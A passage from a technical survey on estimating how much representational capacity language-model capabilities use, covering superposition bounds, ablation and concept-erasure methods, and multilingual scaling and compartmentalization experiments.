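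Missing features distort a capacity estimate more than split features do. If an autoencoder splits one feature into two entries with the same direction, the feature is counted twice, but each entry gets half the capacity, so the total stays the same. If the autoencoder misses a feature, the feature's overlaps with other features are also left out of the calculation. For example, if it finds all 200 of the capability's features in the 1,000-feature example but only half of the other 800, the capability's estimated capacity rises from 18 to 29 dimensions. The trace formula avoids this error because the covariance matrix includes every feature, whether or not anyone has identified it.

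### How many features can fit

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that a space with 768 dimensions can hold about ten times that many directions if cosine similarities of around 0.1 are acceptable. It notes that theoretical bounds are still far from what constructions of such sets achieve.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates the number for real language models. The first step is to decide how much overlap a model tolerates. Guha takes the cosine similarities between all pairs of token vectors and sets the limit two standard deviations above their mean, which gives 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. The second step is to find out how many directions can stay below such a limit. Guha optimised sets of up to 32,000 vectors to overlap as little as possible and fitted a formula to the results:

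number of directions ≈ m × exp(m × ε² / 1.293)

where ε is the largest overlap allowed. A more flexible version of this formula gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, which is 4,096 wide. Across most of the models with low overlap between token vectors, the estimates range from about 100,000 to 100 billion.

These figures are very uncertain. The estimate for Llama is more than a thousand times larger than any set of vectors that Guha optimised. It is also sensitive to the limit on overlap. In a model 8,192 wide, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore recommends the numbers mainly for comparing models, and stresses that they are estimates of what could fit, not of what a model has learned.

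The two steps also define overlap differently. The formula requires every pair of directions to stay below the limit, whereas a limit two standard deviations above the mean allows a few per cent of pairs to exceed it. Llama's 32,000 token vectors therefore do not all stay below its limit. Guha compares them with the about 277 random vectors that could, and argues that trained token vectors are packed more efficiently than random ones. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, two standard deviations above the mean is only 0.031, so by this measure Llama's token vectors overlap more than random ones.

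The network has to read features even when several are active at once, so having room for many directions is not enough. If 16 other features are active at full strength and each overlaps with a given feature by 0.0645, they could together produce a false signal as strong as the feature itself. This is the worst case, because overlaps usually differ in sign and partly cancel.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much width is needed for n features when k are active at once. If any recovery method is allowed, a width proportional to k × log(n/k) is enough. If a fixed linear readout must recover every feature to within a given error, a width proportional to k² × log n is enough, and they proved that no arrangement of the features works with much less. They also showed that adding an offset and an activation function to each readout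 does not substantially raise the number of features a network can store.

Garg and colleagues also proved that features can remain readable even when their directions overlap strongly, as long as each feature's readout direction is nearly at right angles to the other features' directions. The original definition of feature capacity uses each feature's own direction as the readout, so it can understate how well a network could read that feature. The alternative definition avoids this problem by using the best linear readout.

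Under the linear formula, increasing the number of features from a million to a trillion only doubles the width required, whereas doubling the number active at once quadruples it. A capability with thousands of features that are rarely active together may therefore need less additional width than one with a few dozen that are always active.

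## What removing dimensions shows

A network can represent information that it hardly uses. For example, GPT-2 small kept choosing the right names without Munigety's fifteen features. Correlations between matched inputs measure only what a network represents. To find out what it uses, researchers remove part of the activation and see what the network can no longer do.

### Projecting off a subspace or onto it

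Take k directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, as the columns of a matrix U, and let μ be the mean activation. The part of an activation h that lies in their subspace is UUᵀ(h − μ). We can remove this part or keep nothing else:

remove: h → h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

keep only: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

The later layers then run as usual on the edited activation. In the toy network, removing the language direction from the French recipe's activation, (3.0, −1.0), leaves the topic component, (2.4, −1.8). Keeping only the language direction leaves (0.6, 0.8).

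Removing a subspace tests whether the target capability depends on it, and keeping only that subspace tests whether it is enough for the capability. Either way, the researcher also has to test unrelated capabilities, because deleting the entire activation would destroy the target capability too.

Another control is to remove random directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports this control for a direction that can produce a particular behaviour in a language model. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers but preserved the behaviour. This control is too easy to pass if the chosen directions have much more variance than random ones, so a fairer version would match the variance as well as the number of directions.

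The same study removes its direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore what an edit at a single layer removes.

### What replaces the removed part

The formulas above replace the removed part with its mean. Researchers also replace it with zero, or with its value on another input, which is called resampling. If the removed part has mean m and variance V, these edits move the activation by different average squared distances:

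| Replacement | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|
| Mean | V |
| Zero | V + \|m\|² |
| Value from a random input of the same kind | 2V |

Replacing a value with its mean is the smallest edit, but it can create an activation that never occurs naturally. In the toy network, for example, language is always +1 or −1, but its mean is 0. Resampling always gives a natural value for the language, but half the time it is the wrong one, so the network receives false information instead of none.

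*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared these choices by replacing the values of half the neurons in the attention layers of several models. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. This fell to 50% with mean replacement, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with resampling. Replacing each neuron's value with its most common one reduced accuracy the least, to 51%. Mistral's accuracy therefore fell by between 9 and 42 percentage points, depending on the replacement method.

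The researchers attribute the damage partly to lost information and partly to noise from unusual activations. Their resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which may have added to the noise. Replacing activations with zero or with their mean gave similar results because most of these neurons have a mean activation close to zero. The difference could be much larger in a residual stream whose mean is far from zero.

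### How many dimensions one text needs

In the forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) looked for the dimensions that Llama-3-8B needs for a given text. After collecting the residual stream at every token and layer, tailcalled ranked directions by how large the activations were along them. Every layer could then add to the stream only along the n highest-ranked directions, and tailcalled searched for the smallest n at which the model gave the text at least its usual probability.

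Predicting a short text about the meaning of life required 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. Three other texts required between 2,518 and 3,329. When the model generated new text using only the 1,886 dimensions, it stayed on the subject but its grammar broke down, with phrases such as "to find happy". So a subspace sufficient for predicting one text isn't sufficient for writing others like it.

tailcalled expected texts to share some dimensions for English and to have others for their own subject matter. But if two texts use random subspaces with a and b dimensions, their expected overlap is a × b/4,096, and this formula predicted the measured overlaps to within about 1%. For subspaces with 1,886 and 2,518 dimensions, it gives 1,159.

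In a follow-up with 1,291 generated texts, even the least-used direction was used in about half of them. tailcalled took this as evidence that the model has no dimensions reserved for particular domains. He suggested that superposition might explain the result, or that it might come from pooling all layers in the analysis, since a direction may mean different things in different layers.

The follow-up also suggests that the subspaces were not entirely random. Some directions were used for nearly all the texts, whereas with random subspaces and this many texts, every direction's usage should be within about three percentage points of the average.

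A small shared subspace can be easy to miss when comparing pairs of texts, because it barely changes their overlap. Suppose two texts each use 2,048 dimensions, of which 40 are always the same and the rest are random. Their expected overlap is 1,034 dimensions, compared with 1,024 if all were random, a difference of 1%.

The counts are also rough. Going by the post's description, a text of about 75 tokens provides around 2,400 vectors, one per token and layer, which is too few to determine 3,329 directions. Some directions in the larger subspaces may therefore be arbitrary, which would make the overlaps look more random than they are.

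Comparing the subspaces of whole texts is therefore a poor way to find a capability's subspace. The network uses many capabilities to process any text, and a capability that uses only a few directions would be hard to detect among thousands. A more sensitive search would choose directions by their effect on a single task.

### A search for the directions behind one task

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) applies this search to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, which had to judge whether short arguments were valid. One invalid argument was that if a desk is cool then it is pink, and the desk is pink, so it is cool. At one layer, the researchers kept only a small subspace and replaced everything else with its mean over neutral text. They adjusted the subspace to keep the model's answers as close as possible to the original ones.

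Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one at layer 21 of Gemma. These are the average results for the two models on arguments with new content:

| Condition | Accuracy on arguments | Factual questions, word recall and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 99% | Normal |
| Only the subspace kept | 99% | At or below chance |
| Only the subspace removed | 51% (chance is 50%) | Largely unchanged |

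The subspaces also worked for arguments made of invented words and for kinds of phrasing the researchers had left out of the search. Both edits reduced performance on a separate test of multi-step deduction.

These results don't mean that logic takes up only one or two dimensions. Every argument was either valid or invalid, and a linear classifier could already read the answer almost perfectly at or soon after these layers. The subspace had to carry only this one bit to the later layers. Earlier in the network, where the models were still working out the answer, keeping their accuracy generally took more dimensions. (The search can miss smaller subspaces, so all these numbers are upper limits.)

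A subspace could also pass the test by carrying the choice of output. The models answered with a 1 or a 2. In the last layer tested, removing Qwen's subspace ruined its answers to factual questions with options labelled 1 and 2, but not to the same questions with options labelled A and B. At layer 22, removing the subspace did little harm to its answers to factual questions, even those with options labelled 1 and 2, so the subspace there must have held something more specific to the arguments.

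### Variance is a poor guide to importance

From layer 6 of Qwen3-8B onwards, one coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that the subspaces in late layers that preserved the model's answers overlapped with the few dominant coordinates only as much as random subspaces would. The two dimensions at layer 22 therefore probably account for no more than about 0.1% of the variance, yet removing them makes the model fail at the task.

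In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested the opposite case by keeping only the directions of greatest variance in GPT-2's middle layers. Salfati measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction equally hard.

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
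| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance clearly mattered. Salfati also added equally strong noise along each direction and found that, averaged over tokens, GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to noise in every direction. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. This doesn't follow, because if sensitivity is uniform, importance is exactly as concentrated as the variance.

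A more likely explanation is that most of the variance comes from a few unusual tokens with massive activations. The remaining few per cent of the variance could then contain most of what distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another.

Salfati compared the 128 directions of greatest variance in a middle layer of Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predicted the last layer's activations. The two sets overlapped by 4%, compared with about 3% expected for random directions. This is weaker evidence than the table because the calibration data had only 8,192 tokens, which is few for finding predictive directions among 4,096 dimensions.

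The share of variance along a dominant direction can also change abruptly between layers. Delisle and Tan report that in Pythia-160M it rises from 21% in layer 1 to 93% in layer 3, then drops to 6% after the final normalisation. Such directions therefore distort comparisons between layers as well as between models.

A few directions can dominate for reasons other than massive activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) limits the influence of massive activations by first scaling every activation to the same length, and still finds that 30 directions hold 40% to 90% of the variance in six models. One of the six is Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in which tailcalled found that single texts needed thousands of directions.

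A few dozen directions may be enough to read information from a model, even if the model needs more to run. When *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) restricted a linear classifier to the 64 directions of greatest variance, the classifier's ability to rank examples of one class above examples of the other changed by less than one percentage point.

### How much variance truth accounts for

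Truth directions, which separate true statements from false ones, show how much a direction's share of the variance depends on the inputs. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear classifier for each of nine kinds of statement and measured the variance along each classifier's direction in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Kind of statement | Share of variance along its truth direction |
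|---|---|
| Arithmetic with one to three operations | 0.5–1.0% |
| Counting how many of five or six cities are in a given country | 1.1% |
| Whether two cities are both in a given country | 3.3% |
| One or two facts about where cities are | 14–29% |

The figure is about 1% for arithmetic and counting, but much higher for simple facts. One reason may be that the simple statements follow a fixed pattern, so they vary less in other ways. The model also distinguishes true from false less clearly in the harder tasks.

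Even 1% is about 40 times the average share for one of 4,096 directions. But these figures include everything that varies along the direction, so the part due to truth must be smaller. Poulis and colleagues did not remove the directions, so we can't tell from these shares how much the model relies on them.

### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure removes a labelled property, such as gender or part of speech, so that classifiers can no longer detect it. The number of directions removed depends mainly on the method and the labels, so it doesn't reliably measure capacity.

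*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The method trains a linear classifier to predict a property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier can predict the property. If the property has two categories, each round removes one direction.

On word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender associations from 100% to 49%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. The researchers used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies. However, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection keeps linear classifiers from detecting gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

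*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every category has the same mean activation. It is therefore enough to remove the directions along which the category means differ, and K categories have at most K − 1 of these. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

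Neither number measures the capacity that BERT uses for parts of speech. The 17 comes from the number of labels and would be the same for any 18 categories with means in general position. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two categories, however richly the model represents it.

Erasure can also leave information behind. Suppose that along some direction one group always scores 0, while the other scores −1 three quarters of the time and +3 otherwise. Both groups have a mean of 0, but a member of the first outscores a member of the second 75% of the time.

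LEACE is also designed to change everything else as little as possible. It first rescales the activations so that the variance is equal in all directions, then removes the directions along which the category means differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. Suppose topic in the toy network has the direction (1, 0), which overlaps with the language direction. Projecting out the language direction without rescaling would also remove 36% of the topic variance. LEACE removes only language, because the two features are independent and rescaling therefore puts them at right angles.

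How important a property appears depends strongly on the method used to remove it. *LEACE* reports the effect of erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of a language model. The researchers fit the erasure for each layer after editing the earlier ones. They score the model by the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
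|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Predictions from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so the models probably rely on it. Yet even with LEACE, Pythia did worse than if it had ignored the context completely, which suggests that the erasure disrupted much more than the model's use of grammar.

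Removing information can do the most harm in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. When the researchers erased information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, the erasure did the most damage in layer 11 with LEACE and in layer 6 with INLP. Linear classifiers read parts of speech best from layers before layer 11.

### When removal and correlation should agree

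The two approaches should at least find the same directions when the shared factor is a set of categories. The cross-covariance of shared-variable pairs has non-zero eigenvalues only along directions in which the category means differ, and LEACE removes those directions.

They should also agree on importance if no other capability uses these directions, the network uses everything it represents in them, and no other token or layer supplies a copy. Removing the eigenvectors of the cross-covariance one at a time should then steadily weaken the capability without affecting anything else.

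If the correlation is high but removing the dimensions does little harm, the network may not use the information, or it may have another copy. Xu's persona experiment probably shows the effect of another copy, since the model could still read the persona from earlier tokens. If the correlation is low but removing the dimensions does great harm, the capability may depend on directions with little variance, as in Qwen's judgments of arguments.

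Superposition causes a different kind of disagreement, because removing a direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. In the earlier example of 1,000 random features in 100 dimensions, projecting out one feature's direction removes that feature completely and about 1% of the variance of each of the other 999. Together, the others lose ten times as much variance as the target feature, so the target's share of the variance removed is only 9%, which is exactly its feature capacity.

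Removing the whole capability would be far worse. Its 200 features account for 20% of the variance, but their directions span all 100 dimensions, so projecting them out would delete everything. LEACE can't avoid this either, because 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 100 dimensions, however we rescale the space.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, observed side effects of this kind in language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They estimated small subspaces for categories of refusal, such as refusing requests involving deception or copyright. Projecting out one category's subspace also changed the model's tendency to refuse in other categories, often by about as much as in its own.

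These effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace was close to the directions most correlated with the model's decision to refuse or comply. Overlap by itself did not predict their size. Some subspaces overlapped strongly but had little influence on each other, and removing one category's subspace could affect another category much more than the reverse. The harm from removing a direction therefore depends on how later layers use it, as well as on how many features share it.

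## What training under a fixed budget shows

Measuring how much a capability weakens a network's other abilities requires training more than one network, because removing part of a trained network can't show what the network would have used that part for if it hadn't needed it for the capability.

### From a worse loss to a number of parameters

A network's loss is its average error on a task. It usually falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

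loss = L∞ + β × N^(−α)

where L∞ is the error that remains at any size, and α and β come from fitting the curve to networks of several sizes. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, used this curve to convert losses into parameters. They define a task's effective number of parameters as the size at which a network trained on that task alone would reach the same loss.

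Suppose that α is 0.3 and that learning a second task raises the reducible part of the first task's loss (everything above L∞) by 10%. A network trained only on the first task could reach this higher loss with 1.1^(−1/0.3) ≈ 73% as many parameters. The second task therefore effectively reduces the parameters available to the first by 27%. Restoring the first task's earlier loss would require a network 1/0.73 ≈ 1.37 times as large.

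The conversion is sensitive to L∞. If the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05 and L∞ is 1.5, the reducible part of the loss has grown by 10%, and returning to 2.00 takes 37% more parameters. If L∞ is 1.0, the reducible part has grown by only 5%, and returning to 2.00 takes 18% more parameters.

Fernandes and colleagues trained over 200 translation networks with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Most learned two language pairs at once, from so much text that network size was the main limit on quality. For translation out of English, a language pair that made up a fraction p of the training examples effectively used about a fraction p of the parameters, whatever the network's size. The researchers chose p, so this share reflects the training mixture more than the difficulty of the language.

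For translation into English, both pairs did better than this, so their effective parameters add up to more than the network has. This is likely because both tasks involve writing English, and the network can use the same parameters for both.

### Adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended the curve to language models that learn K languages in equal proportions:

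loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here D is the amount of text per language. The formula was fitted to models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 50 languages. The capacity exponent φ was 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages at a fixed model size raises the size-related part of the loss by 16%. The data exponent ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns others.

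Multiplying the parameters by r^(φ/α) keeps the loss the same for r times as many languages with the least compute. Four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. By the same formula, going from one language to 50 takes about 2.6 times the parameters. The second language adds 18% of the original size and the fiftieth only about 1%, so the number of parameters a language adds depends on what the model has already learned.

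The number of extra parameters needed also depends on the amount of text. The factor of 1.4, or 40% more parameters, applies when the text per language is cut by about a third. If each language kept all its text, the fitted formula implies that a model that was compute-optimal to begin with would need almost no extra parameters to reach about the same loss, because the benefit of learning from other languages would roughly cancel the harm from sharing capacity.

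Longpre and colleagues found that languages from the same family, or with the same script, interfere less with each other, but Fernandes and colleagues found no clear difference between combining German with French and combining it with Chinese. The first study measured how much text a model needs to reach a given loss, while the second measured the final loss when text was plentiful. A model may therefore need less text when its languages are related, but not fewer parameters.

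Other experiments give conflicting results on whether adding languages hurts performance on the existing ones. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding languages does not harm a model's English if the amount of English text stays the same. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) holds the text and compute per language constant in models that read text as images, and finds that performance on the original languages declines. A larger model regained the lost performance and did better than the smaller ones on all five benchmarks. The two papers' results are compatible if only the pixel models were near the limit of their capacity.

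The clearest decline comes from a very small network. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a transformer with 1.49 million parameters to correct informal spellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow", in one to twelve languages. On the score used, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than leaving every word alone. The average was 0.312 for languages trained alone, peaked at 0.316 with two and fell to 0.191 with twelve. English fell from 0.384 to 0.088. (These averages leave out Spanish and Italian, on which the model always did more harm than good.)

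Rahbar repeated the experiment with a cap on the total amount of text, and the score fell by 52% instead of 40%. Rahbar concludes that the amount of data does not explain the decline. But under the cap, adding languages leaves less text for each one, so a shortage of text would also produce a steeper fall.

The uncapped version has a similar problem, because training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words. That allows 58 passes through the English data alone, but only seven through the data for all twelve languages. The model also apparently received each word without a label for its language, so it had no way to correct the same spelling differently in different languages, and extra parameters would not help with that. Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate a shortage of parameters from reduced exposure or interference.

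### The same text in separate compartments

Real languages differ in difficulty, vocabulary and how much they have in common. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, removed these differences by encoding ordinary English text in several artificial "compartments". They copied a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens up to eight times and gave every copy its own token numbers. The word "apple" has a different number in each compartment, and at the start of training nothing in the model links these numbers. Everything else about the text is the same, so a model could in principle learn English once and use it in every compartment.

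The models didn't do this. In one with 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 3.93 with a single compartment, 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four. The losses had levelled off after about 131 billion tokens, so more training would probably not have closed the gap. The larger vocabulary gave the models more parameters (73.4 million with eight compartments), but the part that does the computing stayed the same size.

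Two controls show that the extra loss was avoidable. The loss matched that of a single compartment when Howe and Wingate started training with identical token vectors in every compartment, and also when they copied a fully trained model's vectors into new compartments and trained the model for another 2% of the original steps. The network was therefore large enough to handle all the compartments without extra loss, but ordinary training did not find that solution.

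In a third control, the second compartment contained random tokens instead of English. The random tokens made up half of the training data but did not slow the learning of English. So when the second compartment contained English, the slowdown came from the structure the model could learn there, not simply from the compartment's presence.

Howe and Wingate then added translation data, in which the same passage appears in one compartment and then in another. The models quickly learned to predict the second version almost perfectly. Yet with most numbers of compartments, this hardly reduced the loss on ordinary text. A model of about 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern:

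| Compartments | Translation data | Extra loss compared with one compartment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | from little to most of the training data | rises from 0.15 to 0.24 |
| 8 | up to 25% | 0.35–0.44 |
| 8 | 50% or more | 0.19–0.24 |

Translating here probably requires much less than a shared knowledge of English. The original passage is still in the context, so the model only has to look up each token's counterpart and copy it. It can do this with separate knowledge of English for each compartment. Howe and Wingate have no explanation for why translation data helped with eight compartments but not with two.

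They also measured how similar the activations were when the same text appeared in different compartments, a measure close to the correlation estimate. In one experiment, they trained the model directly to make these activations similar. With six or eight compartments, this removed about five sixths of the extra loss and sharply raised the similarity, but with two compartments it did not reduce the loss. In another experiment, with six compartments and 75% translation data, they increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The loss dropped sharply, but the similarity showed no clear trend.

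The second result suggests that the capacity a capability uses can fall without a matching rise in similarity. The evidence is weak because it comes from single training runs and uses cosine similarity, apparently without subtracting the mean. A better test would centre the activations in each compartment and compute the variance share. A low share still would not prove that the model had learned everything twice, since it could represent the same content along different directions in each compartment. Canonical correlations would allow for different directions, but they could be high even if the model had learned everything twice, because both activations represent the same text.

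### Why small networks lose rare tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, explains how the amount of capacity a capability uses can depend on the size of the network. It analyses a linear network that learns many tasks at once and compresses its input into N dimensions. Each task depends on its own features, which are at right angles to those of other tasks. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the variance that the feature contributes to the task's answers, and the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

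Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%, and each task's features have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A network with four dimensions therefore learns nothing about the rare task, although one dimension would be enough to represent that feature.

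If we forced that feature into the four-dimensional network, it would displace one with a utility of 0.059. In a network with 100 dimensions, the weakest feature has a utility of about 0.0001. The rare feature takes up one dimension in both networks, but giving it that dimension sacrifices about 400 times less utility in the larger one.

Huang and colleagues also studied how a small network loses the rare feature during training. Each batch of examples updates the weights. In a small network, the common tasks still have unlearned features, so their updates keep overwriting what the network has just learned about the rare task. A large network has already learned most of the features for the common tasks, so their updates are weak and the rare feature can build up.

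They tested this account by adding artificial tasks to the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to compare pairs of tokens according to an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens. Larger models learned the task even when examples were much rarer in the text. Models learned it less well when the same total number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups, as we would expect if they forget between groups.

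In models that had learned the comparison task, the ordering occupied a single direction in the first layer. One more direction takes up very little room, so the smaller models probably did not fail for lack of space. The training updates suggest interference instead. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction of change the task required, and the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero. Huang and colleagues present interference as one of several causes, and they did not test models trained for much longer than usual.

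### Dividing up the parameters themselves

All these experiments require training more than one network. Donier (2019), in *Capacity allocation analysis of neural networks*, instead divides the parameters of a single trained model among parts of its input. The method applies to linear models that predict one number by minimising the squared error. Setting each independent parameter to its best value imposes one condition on the model's errors. If the columns of a matrix K are these conditions, rescaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another, the capacity allocated to an input direction s of length 1 is

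capacity of s = |Kᵀs|²

Each direction has a capacity between 0 and 1. For any complete set of directions at right angles to each other, the capacities add up to the number of independent parameters.

For example, suppose a model adds two uncorrelated inputs and multiplies the sum by a single weight. If the inputs have the same variance, each gets half a parameter. If the first has three times the variance of the second, the first gets 0.9 of the parameter and the second gets 0.1, because errors in the first input's coefficient matter more. Redundant parameters don't count, so a model that multiplies its input by two weights in a row has only one independent parameter.

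Donier applied the method to simplified versions of WaveNet, a network that generates audio, and found that they allocated capacity to the most recent inputs first. We can add up capacity across inputs but not across layers, because a layer's contribution depends on which other layers we have already counted. Some layers added almost nothing to the rest.

The method's main limitation is linearity. A follow-up, *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (Donier, 2019), extends it to nonlinear layers but gives explicit formulas only for two extremes: a linear layer, and an artificial layer that responds in unrelated ways to almost identical inputs. ReLU, which real networks often use, lies between them.

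The method also divides capacity among inputs, whereas a capability such as tracking the language of a text draws on every word. We could apply the method to a linear readout of the activations, where language may have its own direction, but this would count the readout's parameters rather than those of the network that produced the activations.

### When cost and variance share come apart

When capabilities share parts of a network, learning one can take little capacity from the others, or even improve them. Rahbar's network did best on Turkish when it also learned five other languages. Whatever those languages added to the activations would still have had a positive variance share, because a variance cannot be negative, even though learning them improved the network's Turkish.

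What a network gives up to represent a feature also depends on its spare capacity. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, this loss can be large in a narrow network and almost zero in a wide one. The feature's share of the variance need not change in the same proportion, because it depends on how strongly the network represents the feature and everything else, not on what the network gave up. Bafna and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their small multilingual models got worse even though, according to their theory, the activations had ample room.

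A capability can also use much of a network's capacity while having little effect on any one activation, particularly if it relies on stored facts. Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts. When a model also had to learn the same facts as questions and answers, its recall in the biography format fell to 18.8%, though it answered the questions almost perfectly. When the two formats had separate vocabularies, recall in the biography format fell only to 51.5%.

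The facts must take up many parameters, because the models could not store them all in both formats. But to complete a sentence about one person's birthplace, the activation only has to represent that person and the answer. The facts about the other 14,999 people can stay in the weights, where comparing activations would not detect them.
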